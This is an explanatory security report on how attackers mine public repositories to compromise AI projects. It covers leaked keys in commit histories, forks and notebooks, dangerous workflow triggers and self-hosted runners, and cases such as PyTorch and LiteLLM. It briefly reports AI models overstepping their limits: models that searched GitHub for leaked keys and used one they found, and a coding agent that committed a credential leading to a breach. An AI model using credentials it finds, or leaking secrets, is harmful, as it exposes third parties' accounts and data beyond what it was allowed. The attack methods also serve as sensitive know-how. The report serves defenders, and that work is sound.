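# How attackers search public code repositories for AI projects to compromise

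## How AI code is published and what an attacker can learn from it

Much of the software behind AI systems is public. Developers keep it in repositories, which hold a project's files and a record of every saved change to them, and anyone can read both on sites such as GitHub. Other programmers download the finished software and build on it. A company that has never trained a model may well run one that strangers trained, using libraries that other strangers wrote.

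In a supply chain attack, someone compromises software or a model in order to reach its users. The attacker first does reconnaissance, which means gathering information about possible targets. When AI projects are public, much of this work is just reading. The attacker looks for signals, which are publicly visible features that show a repository is valuable or weak. The attacker also looks for AI artifacts, which are whatever people use to build or run an AI system: model weights, training code, data, configuration, prompts or agent settings.

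### From a code change to a published model

Scrivenet is a fictional model that reads handwritten forms. Three people at a small company maintain it, and clinics and insurers use it. It is published as a code repository on GitHub, a package on PyPI (the index from which Python programmers install software), and a set of weights on Hugging Face, a model hub (a site that hosts models and datasets for download).

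Tom, a user outside the company, notices that Scrivenet misreads sevens written with a crossbar. He can't change the repository directly, so he makes a fork, a copy under his own account from which he can propose changes. He fixes the code that prepares the images and saves the fix as a commit, an entry in the record of changes. The commit includes his name, the time and usually an email address. He then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge his changes into Scrivenet. Outsiders can do this on most public projects.

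An attacker can also use that record to learn who works on the project and to forge commits. *TeamPCP (G1056)*, an entry in the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of attackers, describes a criminal group that copied author names, email addresses and timestamps from real commits to the security scanner Trivy. The group used them to pass off its own commits as the maintainers' work. A project can't easily withdraw its history once it is public. Commits can stay reachable after someone deletes the fork that held them, according to GitHub's *Forks*, and when an owner makes a public repository private, its public forks stay public.

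Tom's pull request triggers a workflow, a file of instructions that the hosting platform runs automatically. GitHub describes a workflow as a series of steps started by an event, such as a new pull request. Each step is either a script or an "action", a reusable component that often comes from another project. The machine that runs the steps is called the runner. Scrivenet's test workflow installs the libraries the model needs, runs the model on twenty scanned forms and checks its answers. Because the file is in the public repository, an attacker can read the whole procedure, including which events start it, whose actions it uses and whether the steps run on GitHub's machines or the company's own. The attacker can also see whether the maintainers pin their dependencies, which means referring to each one by the fingerprint of one exact version so that nobody can replace it unnoticed.

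A second workflow publishes releases, which requires a secret (a password, key or token that grants access to a service). GitHub stores the secret's value separately and the file contains only its name, but a name that mentions a cloud provider suggests that the workflow can reach a cloud account. When a fork triggers a workflow, GitHub withholds every secret except its own token, so Tom's code should run without access to the others. One type of trigger removes this protection, and PyPI's *Security model and considerations* calls it "fundamentally dangerous by design".

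Ilse, one of the maintainers, reads Tom's change, merges it and marks a new version. The release workflow then builds the package and uploads it to PyPI. Scrivenet authorizes the upload through PyPI's Trusted Publishing rather than with a long-lived token, which would work until somebody revoked it. GitHub confirms the workflow's identity, and PyPI issues a token that expires after 15 minutes. This leaves an attacker much less to steal, but PyPI now trusts the workflow itself, and it warns that a weakness there can be as bad as a stolen credential. By default, anyone who can commit freely to the repository can also rewrite the publishing workflow.

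A month later Ilse retrains the model on rented graphics processors and uploads the new weights to Hugging Face under the company's namespace, the account name that begins the model's address. Hugging Face hosts over two million models, in repositories with a commit history much like GitHub's. Every member of an organisation there can contribute to its repositories unless an administrator sets narrower roles. The clinics' servers fetch the new weights from the address they already use.

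The table marks several places on this path where someone who gained control would reach the clinics. Most of its real cases come from SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, part of a framework for protecting software against tampering between author and user. Two cases concern AI packages. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) covers the computer-vision package Ultralytics, and its *Incident Report* (2026) covers LiteLLM, a gateway through which programs call many companies' models.

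| Point on Scrivenet's path | What control of it would allow | A real attack at such a point |
|---|---|---|
| A library, dataset or base model that Scrivenet uses | Slipping code or bad data into Scrivenet without touching its repository | event-stream: an attacker controlled a harmless-looking dependency and published a malicious version |
| An account that can commit or merge | Changing the code, or the workflow that publishes it | SushiSwap: a contractor pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor |
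| The platform that hosts the code | Changing any file without a maintainer's account | PHP: an attacker broke into the project's own server and added two malicious commits |
| A workflow or its runner | Altering the package during the build, while the public code stays clean | Ultralytics: the attacker came in through the project's workflows, then used its PyPI token (PyPI) |
| The token for PyPI | Uploading a package that never passed through the repository | LiteLLM: attackers published releases that harvested users' credentials (PyPI) |
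| The account on the model hub | Replacing the weights at an address users already trust | Codecov, the nearest case: an attacker used leaked credentials to replace a file that users downloaded directly |
| The name that users type | Catching people who mistake a lookalike for Scrivenet | Browserify: an attacker uploaded a malicious package under a similar name |

Attackers use these points in sequence. The LiteLLM token leaked through Trivy, the scanner whose maintainers TeamPCP had impersonated, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the breach to the workflow in which the project ran that scanner. Control of one dependency therefore gave access to a workflow, then to a token, then to a package. According to MITRE, TeamPCP also produced malicious packages that carried a project's genuine signature and stole source code from the AI company Mistral. MITRE's entry on the group describes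 in great detail what it did with its access, but lists no reconnaissance technique and doesn't explain how the group picked its targets.

### How MITRE defines the search

MITRE runs two catalogues of attack techniques: ATT&CK, which covers computer systems in general, and ATLAS, which covers AI systems. ATT&CK has the older definition of searching code repositories, listed as technique T1593.003 under *Search Open Websites/Domains* (2022). It describes adversaries searching public code repositories for information they can use to target victims. They may learn which programming languages and libraries a victim uses and who works there, and they sometimes find credentials published by accident.

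The entry names four groups, as of its last revision on 12 May 2026 (a new release of ATT&CK followed on 13 October, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026)):

- Contagious Interview, a North Korean operation that poses as recruiters, found and approached victims through sites such as GitHub.
- HAFNIUM, a group with ties to the Chinese state, discovered leaked corporate credentials in public repositories.
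- LAPSUS$, an extortion group, searched public repositories for exposed credentials.
- ShinyHunters, known for stealing and selling data, went through target companies' GitHub repositories for logins and API keys.

ATT&CK also lists Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that automates such searches. Three of the four groups were looking for credentials, and the other was looking for people. Their entries don't describe attackers studying a project's workflows or dependencies, and none mentions AI. ATT&CK is therefore good evidence that attackers search public code for credentials, but evidence that they study workflows and dependencies has to come from individual incidents.

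ATLAS has its own version, MITRE's *Code Repositories* (AML.T0095.000). It keeps much of the wording but adds AI frameworks, models, datasets, agents and the tools those agents use to the list of what an attacker may learn. The bigger change is that adversaries may also search the repositories of AI tools, models and agent systems that the victim uses but does not own. For example, somebody might study Scrivenet to attack a clinic that uses it, even if Ilse has never heard of the clinic. Attackers can use what they find to phish, log in with a leaked key, or work out which documents a victim's AI system retrieves when it answers questions. ATLAS therefore advises organisations to limit what they publish about their AI systems.

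A companion technique, MITRE's *Acquire Public AI Artifacts* (AML.T0002), covers the search for artifacts in cloud storage and public-facing services as well as in repositories. These may be the software used to train and deploy a model, its training and testing data, or its configuration and parameters. The victim's own artifacts are the most useful, since they may match what the victim runs in production. MITRE is mainly concerned here with attacks on the model's behaviour. An attacker with enough artifacts can build a stand-in model to practise on, and one with pieces of the real model can craft inputs that fool it directly. But a supply chain attacker can also use the training code and configuration to learn which libraries and which base model a project relies on.

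MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues both list searches of public repositories separately from searches by an intruder who already has access. ATT&CK's *Code Repositories* (T1213.003), which shares its name with an ATLAS technique, covers searches of private repositories after a break-in. ATLAS's *Discover AI Artifacts* (AML.T0007) covers searches for AI artifacts in private sources on a victim's system. LAPSUS$ did both kinds of search. It looked for exposed credentials in public repositories, and once inside a victim's network, it looked for more powerful ones in the company's own repositories. A company can log who downloads its private code and cut off an account that suddenly copies all of it, but it has no such control over people who read the code it has published.

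### One victim or any weak project

In defining reconnaissance, MITRE assumes that the attacker already has a victim in mind. The attacker might begin with a particular clinic, find Scrivenet among the software it uses, and then read Scrivenet's repository for a way in. Scrivenet's popularity hardly matters to this attacker, as long as the clinic uses it.

An attacker can also start with a weakness, such as a common mistake in workflows, collect every public repository that has it, and then look at who uses them. Being little known doesn't protect a small project from this kind of search, because the search doesn't depend on popularity. A project's size does affect how much an attacker gains by compromising it, and perhaps how soon the attacker tries.

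According to ATT&CK's description of software supply chain attacks, which Glexia reproduces, attackers may spread a compromised product widely and then pursue only selected victims. AI projects can also be compromised by attackers who did not set out to target AI. Trend Micro found that TeamPCP's campaign did not specifically target AI infrastructure, but compromised LiteLLM as it moved through developers' tools. LiteLLM was still valuable to the attackers because this kind of gateway gathers API keys and cloud credentials in one place.

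### What AI projects add

Scrivenet's steps up to the PyPI upload would be much the same for a calendar app, but AI projects have more parts. In guidance written with partner agencies abroad, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) lists training data, models, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services alongside the software, and warns that each may contain weaknesses.

The most obvious difference between AI projects and other software is the model file. A reviewer can read a small code fix in a minute, but nobody can read gigabytes of weights that way, and in some formats the file can also carry a program. One such format is pickle, long standard for models made with the PyTorch library. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out in order as it loads the model, and that these can run any Python code. Hugging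 Face scans uploads and displays which outside functions each file calls, but warns that the scan is not foolproof. Safer formats exist, but Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) still described the use of pickle as a pervasive security issue. An outsider can see which format a project uses from its file listing.

AI projects also reuse each other's models and data. MITRE's *Model* notes that organisations commonly download an open model and train it further on a small private dataset. A compromised base model can therefore end up in a system even if its owners built everything else themselves. MITRE's *Data* makes a similar point about the large public datasets that many AI projects rely on. If Scrivenet's model page names its base model and training data, as such pages often do, an attacker learns of two more places to look.

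Attackers may also want computing power, which is expensive and easy to turn into money. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* that the malicious Ultralytics releases installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. A project's accounts can be worth stealing for the same reason. On Hugging Face, an account that publishes a model can also rent graphics processors and run jobs on them at the owner's expense. Scripts that start training runs on a rented cluster suggest that somebody on the project has credentials for one.

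Much AI work also happens in notebooks, which are documents that combine code, notes and the code's output. Saving a notebook also saves the output. Ilse's notebook for the crossed sevens might contain a few lines of a clinic's data, the path to an internal server, or a key that she printed once to check that it worked. A reviewer who looks only at the code would miss all of these.

Dependencies are a problem for all software, but AI projects rely on packages that are young and change fast. LiteLLM, for example, dates from 2023. LiteLLM says the two malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes on 24 March 2026. Willison (2026), in *25th March 2026*, cites an analysis by Daniel Hnyk that counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. Some of those downloads were automated, so the number of people affected is unclear. Hnyk also found that 2,337 packages depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them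 had not pinned it in a way that would have excluded the malicious versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the software, did pin its dependencies, and customers who ran it were not affected. Because projects list their dependencies in public files, an attacker can also check whether they are pinned, in one project or across thousands.

The newest addition is the settings file for a coding agent, an AI model that reads a repository and can run commands or change files in it. Teams often commit this file so that everyone's agent works the same way. An outsider can read in it which commands the agent may run without asking permission and which outside services it can reach. MITRE gives credentials from agent configuration as an example of what leaks. Scrivenet's file contains no keys, but anyone who opens the repository can see that the agent may run the tests and open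 web pages without asking Ilse.

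## Access keys left in code, old versions and employees' repositories

Scrivenet's agent file contains no keys, but suppose the saved output of Ilse's notebook includes an access token that allows uploads to the company's Hugging Face namespace. She commits the notebook to the public repository in the morning and notices the mistake after lunch. Anyone who copied the token in between can log in as the company and replace the weights that the clinics' servers fetch, without needing to find a flaw in any software.

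Many secrets stay public for years. Truffle Security, which makes a program for finding secrets, searched 224 million public repositories and found 543,699 credentials that still worked in July 2026 (*GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them*, 2026). Half of them had been public for more than two years, and the oldest dated from 2009. The files came from a snapshot of public code collected for training AI models. The snapshot closed in August 2025 and held only the current version of each project, so the count excludes anything developers had already deleted.

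### Why deleting a file does not remove its secret

Ilse deletes the output and commits a clean notebook. Visitors now see only the clean version, but the earlier ones remain unchanged in the record. Each commit has a fingerprint, a long number that depends on the commit's content and on the commits before it. If somebody altered the morning's commit, its fingerprint and all the later ones would change. This makes tampering easy to notice, but it also means Ilse can't easily erase her mistake. An attacker who downloads the whole repository normally gets the old versions too, and can search them all with one program.

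Developers often respond to a leak by overwriting the file, which doesn't fix it. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* followed more than 22,000 working secrets that the company had found in autumn 2025 on GitLab and Bitbucket, two other code-hosting sites. The company told the owners, and six months later 80.9% of the secrets still worked. Nearly two thirds of the developers had done nothing. In 33% of the repositories with live secrets, somebody had replaced the secret with a placeholder but left the original in the history. A few developers had deleted the repository or made it private. That doesn't disable a key that a stranger has already copied, and an owner who has deleted the only copy may no longer know which key to cancel.

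Ilse could also use a tool to rewrite the history as if the token had never been in it. This takes more work and may still not be enough. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the old commits may survive in other people's copies, in forks, in pull requests that refer to them, and in stored pages that anyone with a commit's fingerprint can open. A rewrite can also draw attention to the secret, because someone with an older copy of the history can compare it with the new one and see what is missing. GitHub advises revoking the secret first, after which the rewrite may not be worth doing.

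### Deleted forks and overwritten commits

Commits on GitHub can outlive a deleted fork. In IT Brew's *Watch out data from deleted GitHub repositories might remain online forever* (2024), Truffle Security's chief executive, Dylan Ayrey, explains that forks belong to a shared network. If Tom pastes his own token into an example file in his fork, tests his fix and then deletes the fork, people can still open his commit through Scrivenet's repository. Most users probably don't expect this, because they think of a fork as a separate copy.

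Leon, in *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub*, examined deleted forks of three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company and found 40 working API keys, the secrets that programs use to identify themselves to a service. Like Tom, the users seemed to have forked the project, put a key into an example file, done their work and deleted the fork. Three repositories are too few to give a general rate, but AI projects are prone to this mistake because their examples often need a key before they will run.

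A company can expose its own work in a similar way. Suppose it develops a tool in a private repository and makes an internal fork for features it wants to keep private. If it later makes the original repository public, outsiders can read everything committed to the fork before then. Later commits to the fork stay private. GitHub documents this behaviour and considers it intended, so maintainers can't expect a fix.

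Secrets that developers remove from a repository can remain in its forks, which are copies under other accounts that the original developers can't edit. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an AI agent new abilities. Developers had removed secrets from 107 original repositories, but copies remained in more than 50 forks.

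A developer who notices a leak quickly may try a "force push", which moves the project back to an earlier commit. The dropped commit no longer appears in the project's history, but GitHub keeps it, and anyone who knows its fingerprint can open it. These fingerprints are public because GitHub publishes a feed of events in public repositories, and GH Archive, an independent project, has stored that feed for more than a decade. If Ilse force-pushes over her notebook, the archive records the push and which commit she dropped. Leon, in *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, puts the number of dropped commits that are still readable in the tens of millions.

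The security researcher Sharon Brizinov searched these events from 2020 onwards and found thousands of active secrets. Brizinov writes in *How I Scanned all of GitHub’s “Oops Commits” for Leaked Secrets* that deciding which ones mattered was harder. One method was to set aside commits from free email addresses and look first at those from company addresses. An attacker could sort the results the same way.

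One of the secrets was a developer's token with administrator rights over every repository of Istio, a widely used program that manages traffic between the parts of large applications. Anyone with the token could have changed Istio's workflows and published new releases. Istio's team revoked it when Brizinov reported it. The case is good evidence that a single dropped commit can be enough to start a supply chain attack, although Istio is not an AI project.

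### Searching a company's people as well as its code

In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz published a study of the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a search with three dimensions, which it calls depth, perimeter and coverage.

Wiz searched deeper than the current files, reading full commit histories, forks and deleted forks. It also searched gists, which are short pieces of code that people share on GitHub outside any project, and the forks of those gists. Finally, it searched workflow logs, which record what a workflow printed as it ran. GitHub hides registered secrets in these logs, but it may not recognise a key that a developer typed directly into a script. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 incident in which 4.7 million exposed logs from the build service Travis CI revealed more than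 73,000 credentials.

Perimeter means searching the accounts of people connected to a company. Wiz began with the public members of each company's GitHub organisation, then added likely colleagues, such as the organisation's followers, code contributors, and people whose account names mentioned the company. It also matched accounts on Hugging Face and on npm, an index of JavaScript packages. After confirming who belonged, it searched their personal repositories and gists. Wiz found a leaked secret for one company even though it had no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub.

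Employees' personal repositories can expose company keys because people use those keys in side projects. An employee might test a training script at home, under her own account, with the company's token pasted into it. If the company scans only its own repositories, it won't find the token. In an earlier scan, Wiz's *Leaking Secrets in the Age of AI*, 56% of the secrets that could affect a company were in employees' personal repositories. The sample was not systematic, so the share may differ elsewhere. But GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* also describes developers using real company credentials in prototypes under personal accounts.

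Coverage means recognising more kinds of secret, especially keys for newer AI services. Searching along all three dimensions, Wiz found verified leaks at 65% of the companies, excluding the few on the list with no presence on GitHub. Wiz doesn't say how many it excluded, but the 65% must be around 30 companies. An attacker couldn't necessarily have taken over all of them, since some leaked keys give access to very little and Wiz rates secrets in members' own repositories as less likely to matter.

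In one serious leak, at a company Wiz doesn't name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork gave access to about 1,000 private models. A search of the company's current files would have missed the token. Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies failed to reach anyone or got no reply.

### How a scanner recognises a secret

A secret scanner has to find a few dozen characters in millions of lines of text. Attackers and maintainers can use the same scanners, some of which are free.

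The easiest secrets to find have a known format. *Argus* (2025), a paper on detecting leaks, notes that many services begin every key with the same few characters or give it a fixed length and structure. Scanners report any text that matches a rule written for that format. A password that a person or program made up has no such format, so scanners also measure randomness, since a good key lacks the familiar letter patterns of ordinary words. Entropy, a common measure of randomness, is zero for a string of eight identical letters and three bits per character for a string of eight different ones. Scanners can also use the surrounding text, because a random string is more suspicious next to the word "password".

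Code contains many random strings that are not secrets, such as commit hashes. A scanner can therefore test a suspected key by sending it to the service with a harmless request, such as asking which account the key belongs to. If the service accepts the key, the key is still active.

In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about 10 million websites for keys to 14 services. The format rules produced roughly two million candidates, but only 1,748 (0.09%) worked, which shows how much it matters to test them. Nearly all the false alarms came from a loose rule for GitHub tokens, which also matched tracking numbers and file fingerprints. Telegram's tokens have a more distinctive structure, and 85% of those candidates worked. Many candidates for OpenAI and Stripe were properly formed keys that their owners had already revoked. The proportions may differ in repositories,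 but the same rules produce the same kinds of false alarm there.

AI models can also find keys and try them. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training* that OpenAI disclosed its models had searched GitHub for leaked keys during training. In *OpenAI Emailed Me About a Leak I Didn't Own*, Kenst (2026) describes a warning from OpenAI that one of its models had found a token for Mailinator, an email testing service, in a public repository and used it.

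Scanners can miss keys from new AI providers because somebody has to write a rule for each new key format. To check whether a key is valid, the scanner must also know how to query each service. GitGuardian has seen keys for more than 1,270 providers and says providers often change their systems without notice. In its earlier scan, Wiz listed 23 kinds of AI key that at least one popular scanner missed. GitHub's scanner relies on providers to register their formats. Wiz found especially large numbers of unaddressed leaks for Chinese AI platforms.

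GitGuardian gives the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example of the delay, having found 113,000 new DeepSeek keys on public GitHub in 2025. *26,400 Valid Cloud and AI Keys Exposed on Gitee* (Jungco, 2026) reports that a scan of Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, also found working keys for DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud, among others. The delay favours attackers because a maintainer wants a scanner that recognises every service the team might use, while an attacker who is after one provider's keys can write a single rule.

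### What GitGuardian's totals measure

The most cited counts come from GitGuardian, a company that monitors public commits on GitHub. It found 28.65 million new secrets in commits made during 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 (about 4.5%) were for AI services, an increase of 81%. Eight of the ten fastest-growing types of secret were tied to AI. Some of the growth may come from better labelling. GitGuardian added 105 detection rules for particular services in 2025, many of them for AI, and says it can now identify keys it might once have classed as generic.

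Most of the counts in this field come from companies that sell scanning and so have a commercial interest in large numbers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) calls GitGuardian's figure for 2024 "a vendor measurement, not a census". The total depends on what the company counts as a secret, how it treats duplicates and which formats its rules cover. GitGuardian originally reported 23.8 million for 2024, but now shows about 21 million after rechecking its old data with a better filter for false alarms. The 34% increase is measured from the lower figure. GitGuardian also counts keys with a very distinctive format without checking that they work.

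How long secrets last is a better guide to the danger. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as working in 2022. More than 64% still worked, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. An attacker who searches commits from several years ago for secrets therefore has a good chance of finding one that still works. Companies often leave old keys alone because several systems depend on them, and replacing a key in one system can break another.

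GitGuardian also found secrets in 3.2% of the commits that listed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as co-author, compared with 1.5% of all public commits in 2025. For much of the year, the Claude Code commits were about twice as long as others, so each had more room for a mistake. The difference had disappeared by December, when the rate was 13 secrets per 1,000 commits, about the same as for people working without the agent. The 3.2% average is hard to reconcile with the monthly figures, which peaked at only 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August. The decline is probably more reliable than the average.

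In November 2026 Together AI, which runs open models for paying customers, disclosed that one of its coding agents had committed a credential to a public repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the credential opened a private Hugging Face repository containing samples of customers' prompts, and that an intruder downloaded the samples.

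### Notebooks, agent configuration files and hosted apps

In its earlier month-long scan of thousands of public repositories, Wiz found hundreds of working secrets. Notebooks were by far the worst file type. The most common secrets in them were tokens for Hugging Face, followed by keys for OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud and for Weights & Biases, a service that records training runs.

A developer can handle a key correctly in a notebook's code and still leak it in the output. In one of Wiz's examples, the code loaded a key from outside the notebook, as security guides recommend, but a later line printed the loaded settings. In others, a debugging function displayed the key along with everything else. Error messages can also reveal folder names and network details, which help an attacker even when no key is present. The usual way to keep files out of a repository helps little, because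 it can exclude a whole notebook but not the output alone.

Most of the five most common secrets Wiz found were related to AI, although Wiz had not gone looking for AI projects. The post gives the number as four in its summary and three in its body. Wiz chose repositories by how actively people were developing them and has not published its full method, so other samples could look different. Brizinov found that the leakiest files in overwritten commits were environment files, which are plain lists of settings that often include passwords. People may notice a password in a settings file sooner than one in a notebook's output, and so try to erase it more often.

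Access keys now also end up in configuration files for AI agents. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in November 2024. Small programs called MCP servers connect the agent to a database, a search engine or a design tool, and each connection may need its own key. Developers often write these keys into the configuration file that lists the connections.

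Setup guides have encouraged this. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, Oliveira and Fiser examined the code and documentation of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 48% recommended keeping secrets in an environment file. They describe the alternative as writing the secrets into the configuration file. Either method stores the keys for several services in one unprotected file. If Ilse follows such a guide and commits the file, she publishes every key in it.

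GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it tested them. The status of the other 21,891 is unknown. Their owners may have revoked some, and others may never have been real keys, but some may still work, because GitGuardian warns that many secrets cannot be checked automatically. Of the secrets that worked, Google keys were the most common at 19.2%, followed by logins for PostgreSQL databases at 14%.

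Model hubs host apps that let visitors try a model in a browser, and some of these apps also expose access tokens. On some hubs, anyone can read the apps' code. In a June 2026 study, Gu and colleagues collected 972,546 public apps from Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope and found 3,418 unique tokens in 4,846 of them, or about one app in 200. There were fewer tokens than apps because developers reuse them. Most were in source code, but several hundred were in container images, which package an app with everything it needs to run. One official image contained a token belonging to the hosting company's team, and 76 other apps had inherited it.

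Hugging Face already scanned its repositories for secrets, so these tokens had got past at least one scanner. Some developers followed the platforms' instructions to store secrets separately from the code, but then leaked them through logs that outsiders could read. Gu and colleagues flagged 936 apps as possible cases of this. They checked 500 by hand and confirmed a leak in 94, which suggests fewer than 200 real cases among the 936.

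### What each kind of key opens

How useful a key is to a supply chain attacker depends on the service and the key's permissions. A read-only key may expose private work, while a key with write access may also let the attacker change what other people download.

| Key for | What it may open | Use in a supply chain attack |
|---|---|---|
| A model hub, with permission to read | Private models and datasets | Studying a model before attacking the people who use it |
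| A model hub, with permission to write | The models and data that an account publishes | Replacing weights at an address that users trust |
| A service that records training runs | Training data, settings and results | Learning which data and base models a project depends on |
| A code host or package index | Source code, workflows and releases | Publishing altered software under the project's name |
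| A model provider | Paid use of its models | Little direct reach to users, but the owner pays the bill |
| A cloud account | Graphics processors, servers and stored files | Running programs at the owner's expense, or altering files before release |
| A database | Records, sometimes with permission to change them | Stealing customers' data or corrupting data used in training |

Wiz doesn't say whether the Hugging Face token from the deleted fork gave read-only or write access to the company's private models. Read access was enough to steal the models, and write access would also have put everyone who ran them at risk. At the same company, employees' keys for Weights & Biases exposed the training data of many private models.

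A leaked key can also help an attacker find more places to search. Wiz found keys belonging to LangChain, a company that makes tools for building AI applications. The keys gave access to LangChain's monitoring platform and let anyone who held them list the organisation's members. An attacker could then search those members' personal repositories. LangChain fixed the leak.

An attacker can reach a project's users most directly through publishing rights, which may belong to a program instead of a person. A GitHub App, for example, is an automated tool that a project authorises to act in its repositories, and it has its own key. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 leaked App keys that still worked, some with administrator access.

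Attackers can use a key with no publishing rights to get one that has them. *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack that began with a leaked LiteLLM master key that nobody had revoked. The attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens, took over a release workflow and published a malicious package on PyPI. The package stole credentials from the people who installed it.

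## Build workflows and coding agents that act on outsiders' input

An attacker can use a stolen key to take over a release workflow. Sometimes the attacker doesn't need one, because the workflow already holds the keys and starts when a stranger opens a pull request or reports a bug. The file that controls the workflow is public, so the attacker can check for this before contacting the project.

*Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) explains that a workflow groups its steps into jobs, each with its own runner. The workflow file lists the steps and the trigger, which is the event that starts a run, and may also set permissions and name secrets. A reader can usually tell from the file who can start a run, whose code it executes, what it may change and which accounts it can reach.

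### How harmless settings become dangerous together

Suppose Ilse adds a workflow that labels each new pull request. Adding a label changes something in the repository, so she picks a trigger that gives the run the project's own privileges, even when the pull request comes from a fork. This is safe because the workflow follows only her instructions and never opens Tom's files. Scrivenet's test workflow runs Tom's code, which is also safe because the run has no secrets and can't change anything.

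A few months later, Ilse wants the test results to appear as a comment on each pull request. The labelling workflow already has write permission, so she copies the test steps into it. Every setting she uses was already somewhere in the project, and the tests still pass, but code from any stranger's pull request now runs with permission to change the repository.

An advisory from GitHub Security Lab, GitHub's team of vulnerability researchers, describes a workflow with this problem. The workflow fetched the files from a pull request and ran a set-up component from them with permission to change the repository's contents. A stranger could have supplied a malicious version of that component. The workflow also inserted the name of the contributor's branch into a script, which gave an attacker a second way to attack it.

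### The main classes of weakness

GitHub has two main triggers for pull requests. With the ordinary one, a run that starts from a fork gets no secrets except a read-only token. The other, pull_request_target, runs with the project's privileges, and PyPI advises maintainers to avoid it when they build and release software. It is meant for jobs like Ilse's labels, but it becomes dangerous when the workflow also runs the contributor's files. Even a test script or an installation file can contain commands. A third trigger starts one workflow when another finishes. A privileged workflow started this way may pick up files that a stranger's code left behind in an earlier, unprivileged one.

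An attacker may not need to contribute any code. Workflows often use details of the event that started them, such as the title of a pull request, the text of a bug report or the name of a branch (a separate line of changes within a repository). GitHub can paste this text into a command before the machine runs it, and the machine then can't tell Ilse's part from Tom's. A branch name like "crossed-sevens" is harmless, but branch names may also contain characters that a command line treats as the start of a new instruction. GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack* notes that this technique has been publicly known since 2021.

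GitHub also gives every run a temporary token for the repository. If Ilse doesn't specify what the token may do, it gets the repository's default permissions, which may include write access. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) explains that an attacker who takes control of a job can use broad permissions to push code, reach secrets or change important settings. In an AI project, the attacker might replace a model file attached to a release.

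Most workflows run other people's code in the form of actions. Maintainers usually refer to an action by a version label such as "v4", which the action's owner can move to different code at any time. Somebody who takes over the action can then run code in every workflow that uses the label, as attackers did with tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025. Pinning the action to a full commit hash prevents this. An attacker can read a workflow for unpinned actions to find other projects they could compromise to reach this one.

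The risk also depends on which machine runs the job. GitHub's own runners start fresh for each job, but a project can attach its own machines instead. AI projects have a particular reason to do this, since testing a model may require graphics processors. By default, these machines keep files and running programs from one job to the next, so a stranger's job can leave behind a program that waits for a job with more access. GitHub recommends against using them with public repositories. The workflow file usually shows which kind of runner a job uses, and the public log of a run may show the machine's name.

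### PyTorch: one corrected typo

In 2023 the security researcher Adnan Khan found that GitHub had made this mistake itself. In *One Supply Chain Attack to Rule Them All* (2023), Khan describes gaining access to GitHub's internal systems and secrets. An attacker could very likely have used that access to alter the images GitHub builds its runners from, and so reach every customer who used those runners. GitHub paid Khan $20,000.

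Khan and John Stawinski, a researcher at the security company Praetorian, then searched for other projects with the same weakness. One was PyTorch, a library used to build many AI models. They reported the problem to Meta in August 2023. Stawinski published an account on 11 January 2024, according to Wiz's *PyTorch GitHub misconfiguration* (2024).

Nearly everything they needed was public. They used a tool that reads workflow files and logs to find several long-lived machines that belonged to the project, and a machine's name in a log confirmed the finding. PyTorch had more than 70 workflows, and Stawinski describes choosing among them as one of the most difficult parts of the operation. The files also listed the names of the project's secrets. Judging by their names, these appeared to include keys for uploading releases to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the automated accounts that help run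 the repository.

The setting that decides whose workflow runs need approval was not in any file. By default, GitHub requires a maintainer to approve runs from people who have never contributed to the project, but not from earlier contributors. A project can choose a stricter rule. Khan and Stawinski looked through PyTorch's old pull requests, saw that earlier contributors' workflows had run without approval, and concluded that the project used the default.

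They therefore needed to become contributors, which they did by correcting a typo. SecurityWeek's *New Class of CI/CD Attacks* explains that this let them run workflows on the project's machines. They opened a draft pull request with an altered workflow, and three of PyTorch's machines ran their commands. On one of these machines, they waited for a job with a more powerful token, used that token to reach other secrets, and deleted the logs of their own runs. The tokens they obtained gave access to more than 93 repositories, and the Amazon keys could be used to upload releases. They changed the title of a release to prove their access.

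Another researcher had broken into a PyTorch runner earlier the same year, so one report had not been enough to close this route. Khan and Stawinski also found vulnerabilities in other projects, including the AI libraries TensorFlow and Microsoft DeepSpeed, according to Legit Security's *GitHub, PyTorch and More Organizations Found Vulnerable to Self-Hosted Runner Attacks*.

### Ultralytics: a known flaw that came back

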